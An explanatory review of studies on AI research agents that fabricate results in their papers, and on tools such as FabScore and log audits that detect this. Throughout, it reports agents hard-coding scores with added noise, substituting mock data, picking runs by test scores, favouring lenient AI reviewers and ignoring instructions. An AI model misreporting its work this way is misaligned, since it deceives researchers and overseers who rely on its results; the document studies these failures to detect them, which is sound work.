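Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers with code and extracted 6,978 claims. The agent verified half of them, found fabrications in 21.2%, and could not decide about the remaining 28.8%.

| Source of papers | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
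| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on the mix of papers. Accepted Agents4Science papers had about 90 claims on average and MLR-Agent papers about 18, so each accepted Agents4Science paper counts for much more in the total. A different selection could easily have given 10% or 40%.

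The Agents4Science figures are the most surprising, because people were involved in writing these papers, and the accepted ones had passed three AI reviewers and a human expert. Of the 27 accepted papers with code, 16 contained at least one fabrication, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that papers with more fabrications are less likely to be accepted, but the difference is only six papers and may be due to chance.

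In the accepted papers, 11.7% of claims were fabricated, compared with 53.6% in the rejected papers. But the agent couldn't decide on more than two thirds of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could settle, the gap is smaller, with about 37% fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. The accepted papers also account for about five sixths of the unverifiable claims in the study.

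One weakness of using the fabrication rate as a score is that an author could lower it by deleting code. A project without the relevant script is labeled "no code files", but might have been labeled "experiment fabrication" if it had included the script. The share of verified claims is harder to improve this way, and the accepted papers had the lowest share, at 19.8%.

Among the automated systems, AI Scientist v1 had no data fabrications, probably because users supply its datasets along with the template. MLR-Agent has neither a fixed dataset nor a template, and about a quarter of its fabricated claims were about data. Fabrications appeared in 50% of its papers, compared with 80% in the MLR-Bench study, but the samples and criteria differed. A paper that openly says its data are simulated does not contradict its code, so FabScore need not count this as a fabrication, although the results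 may be worthless as evidence about the real world.

FARS had by far the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues suggest this is due to newer models and a more elaborate design with several agents. FARS also compares the numbers in its drafts with the result files before it finishes a paper, which is close to what FabScore does afterwards. This check should leave few mismatches, and the few that remained were all result fabrications.

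### Hard-coded results and mock data

Experiment fabrication was the most common type, with 1,174 cases, compared with 206 result fabrications and 99 data fabrications. To find out how the fabrications arose, Chen and colleagues had a model summarise the agent's explanations into a list of common reasons and then assign a reason to each case.

In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, the code replaced some part of the experiment with a simulation or a value typed directly into the program. In another 24.0%, it used a wrong formula, for example to calculate the score. In 18.8%, it skipped a step that the paper describes or carried out the steps differently. Ordinary bugs that stopped the code from working accounted for only 3.5%.

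Among the data fabrications, 64.6% involved mock data, which the program generates in place of the real data the paper describes. One rejected Agents4Science paper reported that its method improved on older ones by 15–30% at finding anomalies in real datasets, but the project contained no such comparison on any real dataset. The code had a list of scores typed in beside the label "Our Method". A comment in the code correctly described the data as synthetic and created for demonstration, but the paper did not mention this.

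Another 21.2% of the data fabrications involved a dataset that did not exist or had the wrong name. Someone who has only the paper can sometimes catch this by searching for the dataset. A search won't reveal the use of mock data, because the dataset named in the paper may well exist and suit the experiment.

A hard-coded value may not look suspicious in a table. Another Agents4Science submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The paper defined the success rate as the share of episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the program reached the goal within a fixed number of steps. To measure it, a script should run the episodes and calculate the share that succeeded. For example, 171 successes in 200 episodes would give 85.5%.

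The script in the project did not do this. It set a base success rate of 0.85 and used random noise to simulate the measurements:

simulated success rate = 0.85 + random noise

The noise followed a normal distribution, so most values were close to 0.85 and a few were further away. The number did not depend on whether the method had reached its goal in any episode.

The noise makes the result look more like a measurement, so it is harder to question than a bare 85% in every run. Suppose the script draws ten values around 85%, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 4.5 divided by the square root of 10, or about 1.4 points, so the average will usually lie between 82% and 88%. A reported average of 85.5% is well within that range, and the spread of the ten values gives a believable "± 4.5%", which a reader would take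 for the normal variation between runs of a real experiment.

A rerun would not expose the problem either, because nothing in the experiment affects the number and it will come out roughly the same. If the script fixes the random seed, it prints the same figures again. If it doesn't, it may print 84.6% or 86.2%, and the checker will probably attribute the difference to chance.

Someone who reads the script can see at once that the score does not depend on the episodes. A checker who doesn't want to read all the code could deliberately break the method and rerun the evaluation. If a program that does nothing still gets an 85% success rate, the score doesn't measure how well the program works.

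Chen and colleagues suggest that AI systems take such shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. This fits what the MLR-Bench logs recorded after failed runs. But in most of these cases the evidence is the final code, which shows the shortcut but not how the system came to take it.

### What reading finds and what a rerun adds

A checker can find a hard-coded score by reading the code, and can usually find mock data or a wrong formula the same way. Reading the code isn't enough to detect fabricated results, because the code may do exactly what the paper describes even when the number in the paper is wrong. The checker also needs the code's output, either from files saved during the original run or from a new run.

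In most of FabScore's cases, the original files already contradicted the paper. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other saved results, 10.2% conflicted with the output of a rerun, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible. In one FARS paper, a table gave a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file gave 2.2 points for the same setting, and no other file in the project supported the larger figure. Result fabrications also include real numbers taken from the wrong run.

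The percentages show the reasons for the verdicts, which a model assigned afterwards from the agent's explanations. They don't show at which stage the agent found each problem, so they don't establish that reading finds more than eight times as many false results as rerunning does. The agent may consult stored files during the execution stage, so it could have found a conflict with a log then. And since it checks the stored files first, it may never rerun experiments whose results they already contradict, though rerunning them might have exposed many of the same errors.

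Some of the 206 cases are probably in the wrong category. When human experts checked a sample of the verdicts, the agent's most common error was recording a result fabrication where the experts saw an experiment fabrication. It had found a number that disagreed with a log but had not looked further into the code, where the procedure was also wrong.

With these reservations, the figures suggest that a checker should look at the stored results before spending money on computing. Comparing a table with a results file takes little time and needs no special hardware. It also checks the paper against the run that supposedly produced it, whereas a new run might differ for innocent reasons, such as another random seed or a newer software version.

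These differences make a failed reproduction hard to interpret. If a paper reports 85.0% and the rerun gives 84.6%, most people would accept the claim, but they might not if it gave 82%. In their published instructions, Chen and colleagues tell the agent to compare the new result with the paper's, but set no limit on how far apart the two may be. When a result comes from a single training run, a checker would ideally repeat the experiment with several seeds to see how much the score normally varies, but this multiplies the computation needed.

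A rerun is still necessary when the project has no stored results, or when the checker has reason to distrust them. About 21 of the 206 result fabrications were identified by a difference between the paper and a new run. FabScore can mark a claim "verified" without the agent rerunning the experiment, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many verified claims were checked with a new run rather than against existing files. A verified claim can also come from a program that runs as described but breaks the rules of the task it is meant to solve.

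### The same papers under AI review

Chen and colleagues compared FabScore's findings with the public AI reviews that the Agents4Science papers had already received. In the 38 papers with fabrications, FabScore had flagged 1,027 claims. The researchers used a model to check whether the reviews had criticised each of these claims. The reviews had criticised 142 of them (13.8%).

The reviews criticised 51.9% of the data fabrications, 32.5% of the result fabrications and 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. The first figure is based on only 27 cases.

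Chen and colleagues also looked at how reviews found the fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught at least one, 63.3% noticed a contradiction within the paper, such as an abstract that did not match a table. Only two (4.1%) compared the text with code. The rest pointed to implausible mathematics or a lack of numerical evidence.

The 13.8% figure probably understates how well the reviewers did. A claim counts as caught only if a review mentions and criticises that specific claim. A reviewer who says the whole experiment looks simulated may get no credit for dozens of numbers in the tables, although an editor who read the review would know to investigate. If all 38 papers had the conference's usual three AI reviews, 49 out of 114 reviews questioned at least one fabricated claim. That is a much better record, but more than half of the reviews still questioned none.

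The comparison also doesn't isolate how much the code helps. The conference's reviewers were models from 2025, while FabScore used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, and had detailed instructions to look for mismatches. The reviewers had to judge originality, clarity and importance as well. But they did not have the script, so even a more skilled reviewer could not have seen the fixed 0.85 in it.

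### False alarms and missed fabrications

To find out how often FabScore is right, Chen and colleagues randomly selected 30 of the papers from within the different sources and asked six people experienced in AI research to check FabScore's findings on them. Two experts examined each alleged fabrication independently and then agreed on a verdict. The researchers tested two agents on these papers, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4.

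The experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code reported, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 that Codex reported, a precision of 80.1%. Codex's most common mistake was to report an experiment fabrication when the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide. In the confirmed cases, however, the experts agreed with Codex about the type of fabrication more often (92.2%) than with Claude Code (83.8%).

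Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study for its precision, because a false accusation of fabrication is serious. If its precision was the same across all 144 papers, about 20 of the 1,479 fabrications it reported were false alarms.

The experts checked only what the agents had flagged, so the study measures precision but not recall. In the same 30 papers, Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications and Claude Code found 142. If the two agents worked from comparable lists of claims, Claude Code missed at least 128, and its recall on these papers was no higher than 53%. The true rate of fabrication in the study may therefore be well above 21.2%, and some of the claims in the "verified" column, none of which the experts checked, may be wrong.

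In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured recall on known mismatches between papers and code. They collected 92 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce published research or had used its code, and had a model create 543 more by altering code. In one of the real cases, a paper described scaling and shifting a network's values by two learned amounts, but the code first forced both amounts to lie between 0 and 1. A reader of the paper would not know about this restriction, and the code would run without error.

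The researchers gave the papers and code to 22 models and asked them to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. The models had particular trouble with long inputs and with code that contained something important the paper did not mention. The collection includes only mismatches that models or the researchers could confirm once they knew where to look, so confirming a mismatch seems to be much easier than finding one.

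This result doesn't apply directly to FabScore, because the models in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test could not run the code, and the mismatches were often subtler than a score hard-coded in a script. FabScore's agent also has a list of specific numbers to check. But neither study justifies treating a paper as sound because an agent found no fabrication in it.

Some experiments also take too long to repeat. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on a machine with a single graphics processor, and they cite long running times as one reason so many claims remained unverifiable. This affects the largest experiments most, and those are often the ones a reader would least want to take on trust. When a training run takes weeks, the checker usually has to rely on the files from the original run.

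## Reading the run logs for choices the paper leaves out

The files from the original run can also show what else the system tried. AI research systems run many versions of an experiment and keep one. Choosing the version with the best test score and reporting it as if it had been the only one is called post-hoc selection. It usually makes the score in the paper too high, even when the code is correct and the number matches the results file.

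### Why the best of five looks too good

Suppose a system writes five versions of a program, each of which would average 80% accuracy over many tests. The score on any single test varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The system tests each version once and reports the highest score.

That score stays at or below 80% only if all five versions score at or below their average. The chance of that is one half multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 32. In the other 31 cases, the paper overstates the accuracy.

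If the five scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all of them stay below *x* is Φ(*x*)⁵, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one of them does. The highest score is then, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the system reports an average of about 81.2% for a program that really gets 80%.

| Equally good versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
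|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Testing a hundred versions gives only about twice the excess of testing five, but the excess can easily be as large as the improvements that machine learning papers report. In the earlier example of the program that sorts customer comments, the twelve versions in the logs had test accuracies from 78% to 85%, and the older method got 81%. If the twelve were equally good, a spread of seven points would mean a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, because the highest and lowest of twelve scores are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart. The best version would then look about 3.5 points too good, and its real accuracy would be about 81.5%, hardly better than the older method's.

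In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the lead is usually real. The lead also depends on how many attempts the older method had. If the system reports the best of five versions of the new method but runs the old one only once, the new method has an expected lead of 1.16 standard deviations without being any better. If both get five attempts and their scores vary equally, the gains from picking the best score cancel on average.

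A reader of the paper sees only a plausible score, and a rerun with the same random seed reproduces it. A new seed would remove the luck that came from the original seed, but not the luck that came from which comments were in the test set. To discount the score properly, a checker has to know about the other four versions, which are recorded in the logs.

The standard precaution against this in machine learning is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Researchers train every version on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end. The chosen version's validation score is still inflated, but its test score isn't, because the test data weren't used to choose it.

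### A task that no model had seen

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 follow this rule. They also looked for three other faults: picking easy datasets, using test data in training, and reporting whichever measure looks best. Real datasets would have made the results hard to interpret, because the language models inside these systems have trained on much of the web. A high score on a well-known dataset might come from memory, and a system might pick a dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy.

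The researchers therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". To be accepted, a row has to meet several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI research system has to develop a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new rows.

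The researchers made the data themselves, so they could set the difficulty of each dataset and add a known share of wrong labels. Unlike someone checking ordinary research, they knew what score a sound experiment could reach. Both systems ran on their default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for v2 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired.

### Which datasets the systems chose

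To test dataset choice, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, each harder than the one before. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run to hide the order of difficulty. Beside each name they listed the best existing method's score, which was lower for harder datasets. The system had to choose four datasets and justify the choice.

Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list of twenty in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose datasets. A random choice would give those four once in 4,845 tries on average. When the researchers removed the existing scores, the figure was still 79.6%. The list was in random order, so the system favoured neither easy nor hard datasets.

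AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. The researchers had it generate 1,000 research ideas, without running the experiments, and counted how often it chose datasets from each of five levels of difficulty. When it was shown the existing scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it wasn't, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. Only about a third of the ideas named any datasets.

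The reason for this preference is unclear. A dataset with a high existing score is easy, so the system's own results on it will probably look good too. But a high score also leaves less room to improve on the existing method, so choosing such a dataset doesn't clearly make it easier to claim an advance.

A reader can see which four datasets a finished paper used and object that they are too easy, but can't see that sixteen others were available or that the four came from the top of a list.

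### Subsets and invented data

To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% of the test labels in some runs and 30% in others, without telling the system. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, because its correct answers would not match the flipped labels. A score far above that ceiling would mean the program had used the test labels or the system had tested it on other data.

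In 20 runs of each system, the researchers found no case of either one peeking at the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they had been given. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and made up its own dataset in another. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper mentioned the change.

In five of its 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up data, although the task included a script for loading the full dataset. Three of the five runs reported 100% accuracy and one reported 97.48%, even though the ceiling was 80% or 70%. The papers sometimes left out where the data came from. Luo and colleagues suspect this happened because the system's internal feedback seems to reward quick solutions with high scores without enforcing the planned procedure.

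The scores alone would not have exposed all of these runs. Agent Laboratory scored 66% on a dataset it invented, which is below the 70% ceiling and looks ordinary. It scored 71% on a subset of the data, which could be chance, because the share of correct labels in a random subset of 1,000 rows would vary by about 1.4 points. In both cases the evidence was in the code and the logs. In ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling, so even a score of 100% might pass as a success on an easy task.

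Checking scores against the 80% ceiling can also miss peeking at the test labels. Several of Agent Laboratory's programs scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and programs that weak could have trained on some of the test labels and still stayed under the ceiling. The experiment therefore rules out leaks large enough to push a score above 80%, but it rules out smaller ones only if the researchers would have spotted them in the code.

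### Which measure the systems reported

Researchers can also improve a paper by measuring success in several ways and printing the most flattering result. To test for this, Luo and colleagues needed two measures that were equally reasonable, so that a system would have no good reason to prefer one. They invented a pair. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4:

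shape-weighted accuracy = (total weight of the correctly sorted rows) ÷ (total weight of all rows)

If a program sorts a row with four shapes correctly and a row with one shape wrongly, it scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, while its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours.

The researchers then made the two measures give different scores. In one version of the test set, they flipped the labels of 30% of the rows with all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more than colour-weighted accuracy. In another, they did the same to rows with all four colours. On the colour version, a simple program they wrote scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted measure and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one. A system that chose whichever measure made its results look better would report only the shape-weighted score.

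Agent Laboratory chose which measures to report mainly by the order in which the task listed them. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to suggest that it tends to pick the higher figure.

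AI Scientist v2 usually reported both measures. In 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used others, such as the training loss or measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose measures that made its results look better. But a paper that gives a single measure looks the same whether the system picked it because it gave a better result or because it came first in the instructions. A checker has to compare the paper with the task description and the logs to see that another measure was available.

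### The selection test

The experiment on post-hoc selection looked at the step where each system chooses which of its attempts to build on or report. Luo and colleagues found that in both systems, the language model making this choice can see the test results.

To find out how much those results matter, the researchers had the systems carry out 20 projects and took five attempts from the logs of each. The five they chose ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They ran the system's own selection step ten times on each set of five, for a total of 200 trials.

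Then they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the attempt with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that chose by training and validation results would make the same choices as before.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
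|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

AI Scientist v2 never picked the attempt with the worst training and validation results when that attempt also had the worst test score. When the test scores were reversed, so that this attempt had the best one, v2 picked it in 49% of trials. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still most often picked the attempt with the best training and validation results. This may be because its model scores each attempt separately, mainly on how well the attempt follows the plan, whereas v2's model receives all five test scores together.

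The 200 trials repeat 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate projects would be, but a change from 0% to 49% is too large for this to matter much. The reversed scores are an extreme case, since a program that does badly on validation data seldom does best on test data. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how many points this adds to the scores in finished papers, which depends on how many attempts there were and how much their scores varied by chance.

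Both systems had instructions to tune their programs on the validation data, but the selection step still received the test results because the software around the model passes them along with everything else. This is a flaw in the pipeline's design and can happen without any deliberate cheating by the model. A checker may therefore learn more from reading the system's code once than from reading the logs of a single paper, because if the selection step receives test scores, every paper from that system is suspect.

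### Keeping the best attempt without the inflated score

A developer can prevent this by keeping the test set away from the system. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a set of medical tasks for AI research agents, does this. In one task, the agent estimates each patient's probability of returning to hospital within 30 days. It submits its estimates for a hidden test set, whose rows are shuffled and have no patient identifiers. AI Scientist v2, one of the agents tested, still searches through many attempts and picks one, but it doesn't use test scores to choose, so the search can't inflate the final result.

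Under these conditions, choosing the best of several attempts is useful. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested this by having a coding agent attempt the same task three times, discarding attempts that broke the rules, and choosing the best of the rest on one set of data. The chosen program was then scored on data not used in the choice. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was typically 0.0081 higher than that of a single attempt, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. This gain is real but small, and it was smaller still on data from a later year.

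The same work found that a few attempts are enough to get a better program, but that telling which agent is better takes tens of runs of each. To see why, suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two agents' average scores over *n* runs each then has a standard error of √(2/*n*), so *n* has to be 32 for a difference of half a point to be twice its standard error.

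Most machine learning papers claim that one method is better than another, which takes more runs to support than finding a working program does. Trying a method five times and reporting the best attempt is enough to find a working program, but five runs are far too few to support a claim that one method is half a point better. Readers may not be able to tell from the paper whether the system did this, but the logs show how many runs each method had and which ones went into the reported average.

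### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help a checker. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. The checker, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes or no for one fault at a time and had to justify its answer. It saw each project once with only the task description and the paper, and once with the logs and code as well.

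The true positive rate in the table is the auditor's recall, and the false positive rate is the share of sound projects it flagged.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | True / false positive rate, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | True / false positive rate with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 67.0% / 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% / 42.0% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 47.0% / 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% / 22.0% |
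| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 42.0% / 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% / 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32.0% / 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% / 27.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47.0% / 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% / 30.0% |

The auditor's accuracy rose from about chance with the paper alone to about three in four with the logs and code. For post-hoc selection, it found more than twice as many of the faulty projects with the logs and code, while its false alarm rate rose by only two percentage points.

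This result is partly due to how the researchers built the test. The systems rarely or never misused measures or trained on test data, so the researchers planted those faults themselves. To create a leak, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set, and altered the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no trace of the fault, and an auditor with only the paper could do no better than guess. The result for post-hoc selection is more informative because the systems did this on their own.

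The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The code is probably better evidence of a data leak, which is visible in the lines that split the data. To detect post-hoc selection, the auditor needs every attempt and its output, and the final script shows only one attempt.

The auditor's instructions for detecting post-hoc selection may also have limited its performance. They listed four signs to look for: test scores far above the training and validation scores, no explanation of that gap, weak results that the paper left out, and several runs in the logs of which the paper reported only the best. Only the last sign would catch the ordinary case, in which luck adds a point or two and no suspicious gap appears. The printed instructions end with a question about data leakage, apparently copied by mistake from another set. If the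 auditor received them in that form, 67% may be lower than it could have achieved.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four faults. Those values look too small for dataset choice and post-hoc selection, where 200 projects and gains of 15 and 16.5 points would give p-values nearer one in a thousand. Chance is still unlikely to explain any of the four gains.

The figures in the table and the calculations that follow come from the 2025 version of the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 version and gives the auditor's accuracy as 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code as well. By those figures, the logs and code raise accuracy by about 28 points instead of 23.

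### What a flag is worth

The 74% accuracy was measured on a collection in which half the projects are faulty. The share of faulty papers may be very different elsewhere, and that share affects how likely a flagged paper is to be faulty.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 papers for one fault and 500 of them have it. With a true positive rate of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 30%, it flags about 392 of the faulty papers and 150 of the others. About 392 of its 542 flags are therefore right, a precision of about 72%.

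Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 papers have the fault. The auditor flags 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers. Only 78 of its 348 flags are right, a precision of about 22%. The auditor is no worse than before, but there are far more sound papers for it to be wrong about. In general, if *p* is the share of papers with the fault, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate:

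precision = *pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

| Share of papers with the fault | Share of flags that are right, paper alone | Share of flags that are right, with logs and code | Share of unflagged papers that have the fault anyway, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 72% | 24% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 3% |

When reviewers have only the paper, an editor learns almost nothing from a flag, because the share of faulty papers among those flagged is nearly the same as among all papers. If one paper in ten has a fault, a flag from reviewers who have the logs and code raises the probability of a fault from 10% to roughly 20%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3%.

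False alarms are a bigger problem for an editor who checks for all four faults, because a sound paper then has four chances to be wrongly flagged. If the auditor's errors on the four are independent, it would flag about 77% of sound papers at least once, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject most of the sound ones.

A person therefore has to check each flag. This should be quicker than starting from nothing, because the auditor has to support its answer with evidence such as lines of code or log entries. When one paper in ten is faulty, the person would check four or five flags for each real fault. If a system's selection step always sees the test scores, close to 100% of its papers may have post-hoc selection. Nearly every flag for that fault would then be right, but there would be little need for the auditor.

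All of this assumes the logs are complete. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss faults that leave no trace in the logs. A log of one run also doesn't include other runs that the user started and discarded. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, for example, discarded other runs when they chose manuscripts to submit to a workshop. An agent that writes its own log may also leave things out.

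### What the logs of newer agents show

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025 that were built around older models. General coding agents now do much of this work, and they have no fixed selection step for a checker to inspect. The agent decides what to try next, what to drop and what to report.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI. It measures whether agents can invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and the agents' models had not been exposed to the paper about it. In a summary under the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

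The 15% is the best of several results, so a typical attempt presumably did worse. Choosing the best attempt can only favour the agents, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they fell short. It would matter if an agent reported its own best attempt as evidence that its technique worked. Owen and Bye subtitle their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An agent can end up with an inflated claim by selecting a lucky run, using a weak comparison or misreading a file, and a checker would need the record of the agent's runs to tell which had happened.

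Another group studied such records at length. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so their verdicts are not neutral. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

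One of the reviewers, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". An expert can evidently suspect selection from the text alone, at least when the choices are strange enough. But he couldn't learn from the paper what the agent had tried and dropped, or why.

According to the logs, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews from AI tools. If a paper reports only the direction the agent settled on, readers have no reason to ask whether a better one was given a fair test.

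The agents were also selective about their reviews. R&D World reports that they consulted several AI reviewing tools, received conflicting reviews, and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. That tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited it in their final reports. This resembles reporting the best of several test scores, and a checker can detect it the same way, by looking for the other reviews in the logs.

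Reading logs is slow. AI as Normal Technology reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs for a study of two research questions. At fifty hours a paper, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read the logs of the 166 papers that FARS wrote in seventeen days. But the team was trying to understand why the agents failed, and a checker who only wants to count the runs behind one number would need much less time.

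## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Checking one number in a paper requires finding the result it is supposed to describe, not reading the whole log. In papers by recent AI agents, that result often has a different value or is missing from the files. The evidence comes mainly from a benchmark published in October 2026, whose makers released the agents' papers with their code, logs and result files.

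### Follow-up papers on fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had AI agents write follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them affiliated with US national laboratories, proposed the questions from their own work. One question was how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published an answer to any of the fifteen questions, so they set out in advance what a good follow-up would have to contain and achieve.

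Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition the grader would apply, with no time limit. Nine agents attempted all fifteen problems, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are more than a year newer than Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2.

A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity means the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims, so each number must trace to an entry in the logs. Completeness means the submission includes everything the task demanded, such as a dated plan written before the experiments and a training log for every random seed. Sufficiency means the results reach the scientist's standard. Each condition has its own list of questions, and under strict grading a submission that falls short on any question fails that condition.

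None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser standard, which requires 90% of the answers to be satisfactory. Under that standard, GPT-6 Astra passes on integrity 13 times out of 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass 9 times each. The other six agents still never pass, so the stricter standard alone doesn't explain their failures.

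GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, including its own fifteen. It graded each one four times, and a submission passed a question only if at least three gradings passed it. To test the judge, the researchers asked the scientists to assess three anonymous follow-ups to each of their papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of their verdicts on whether a follow-up had achieved its aim. But the scientists answered no questions about integrity, and none of the follow-ups they read was by GPT-6 Astra. The test therefore provides little evidence about the 114 integrity failures or about whether the judge favours its own work.

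### What failed the integrity check

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven groups. A submission can appear in several.

| Problem | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
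| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through all 540 of the judge's gradings question by question. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In FabScore's sample, by contrast, simulated or typed-in values were the most common cause of experiment fabrication.

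Many of the mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described a term in the model that the final simulation never applied. Errors like these don't always change a paper's conclusion, but a reader can't tell which ones do.

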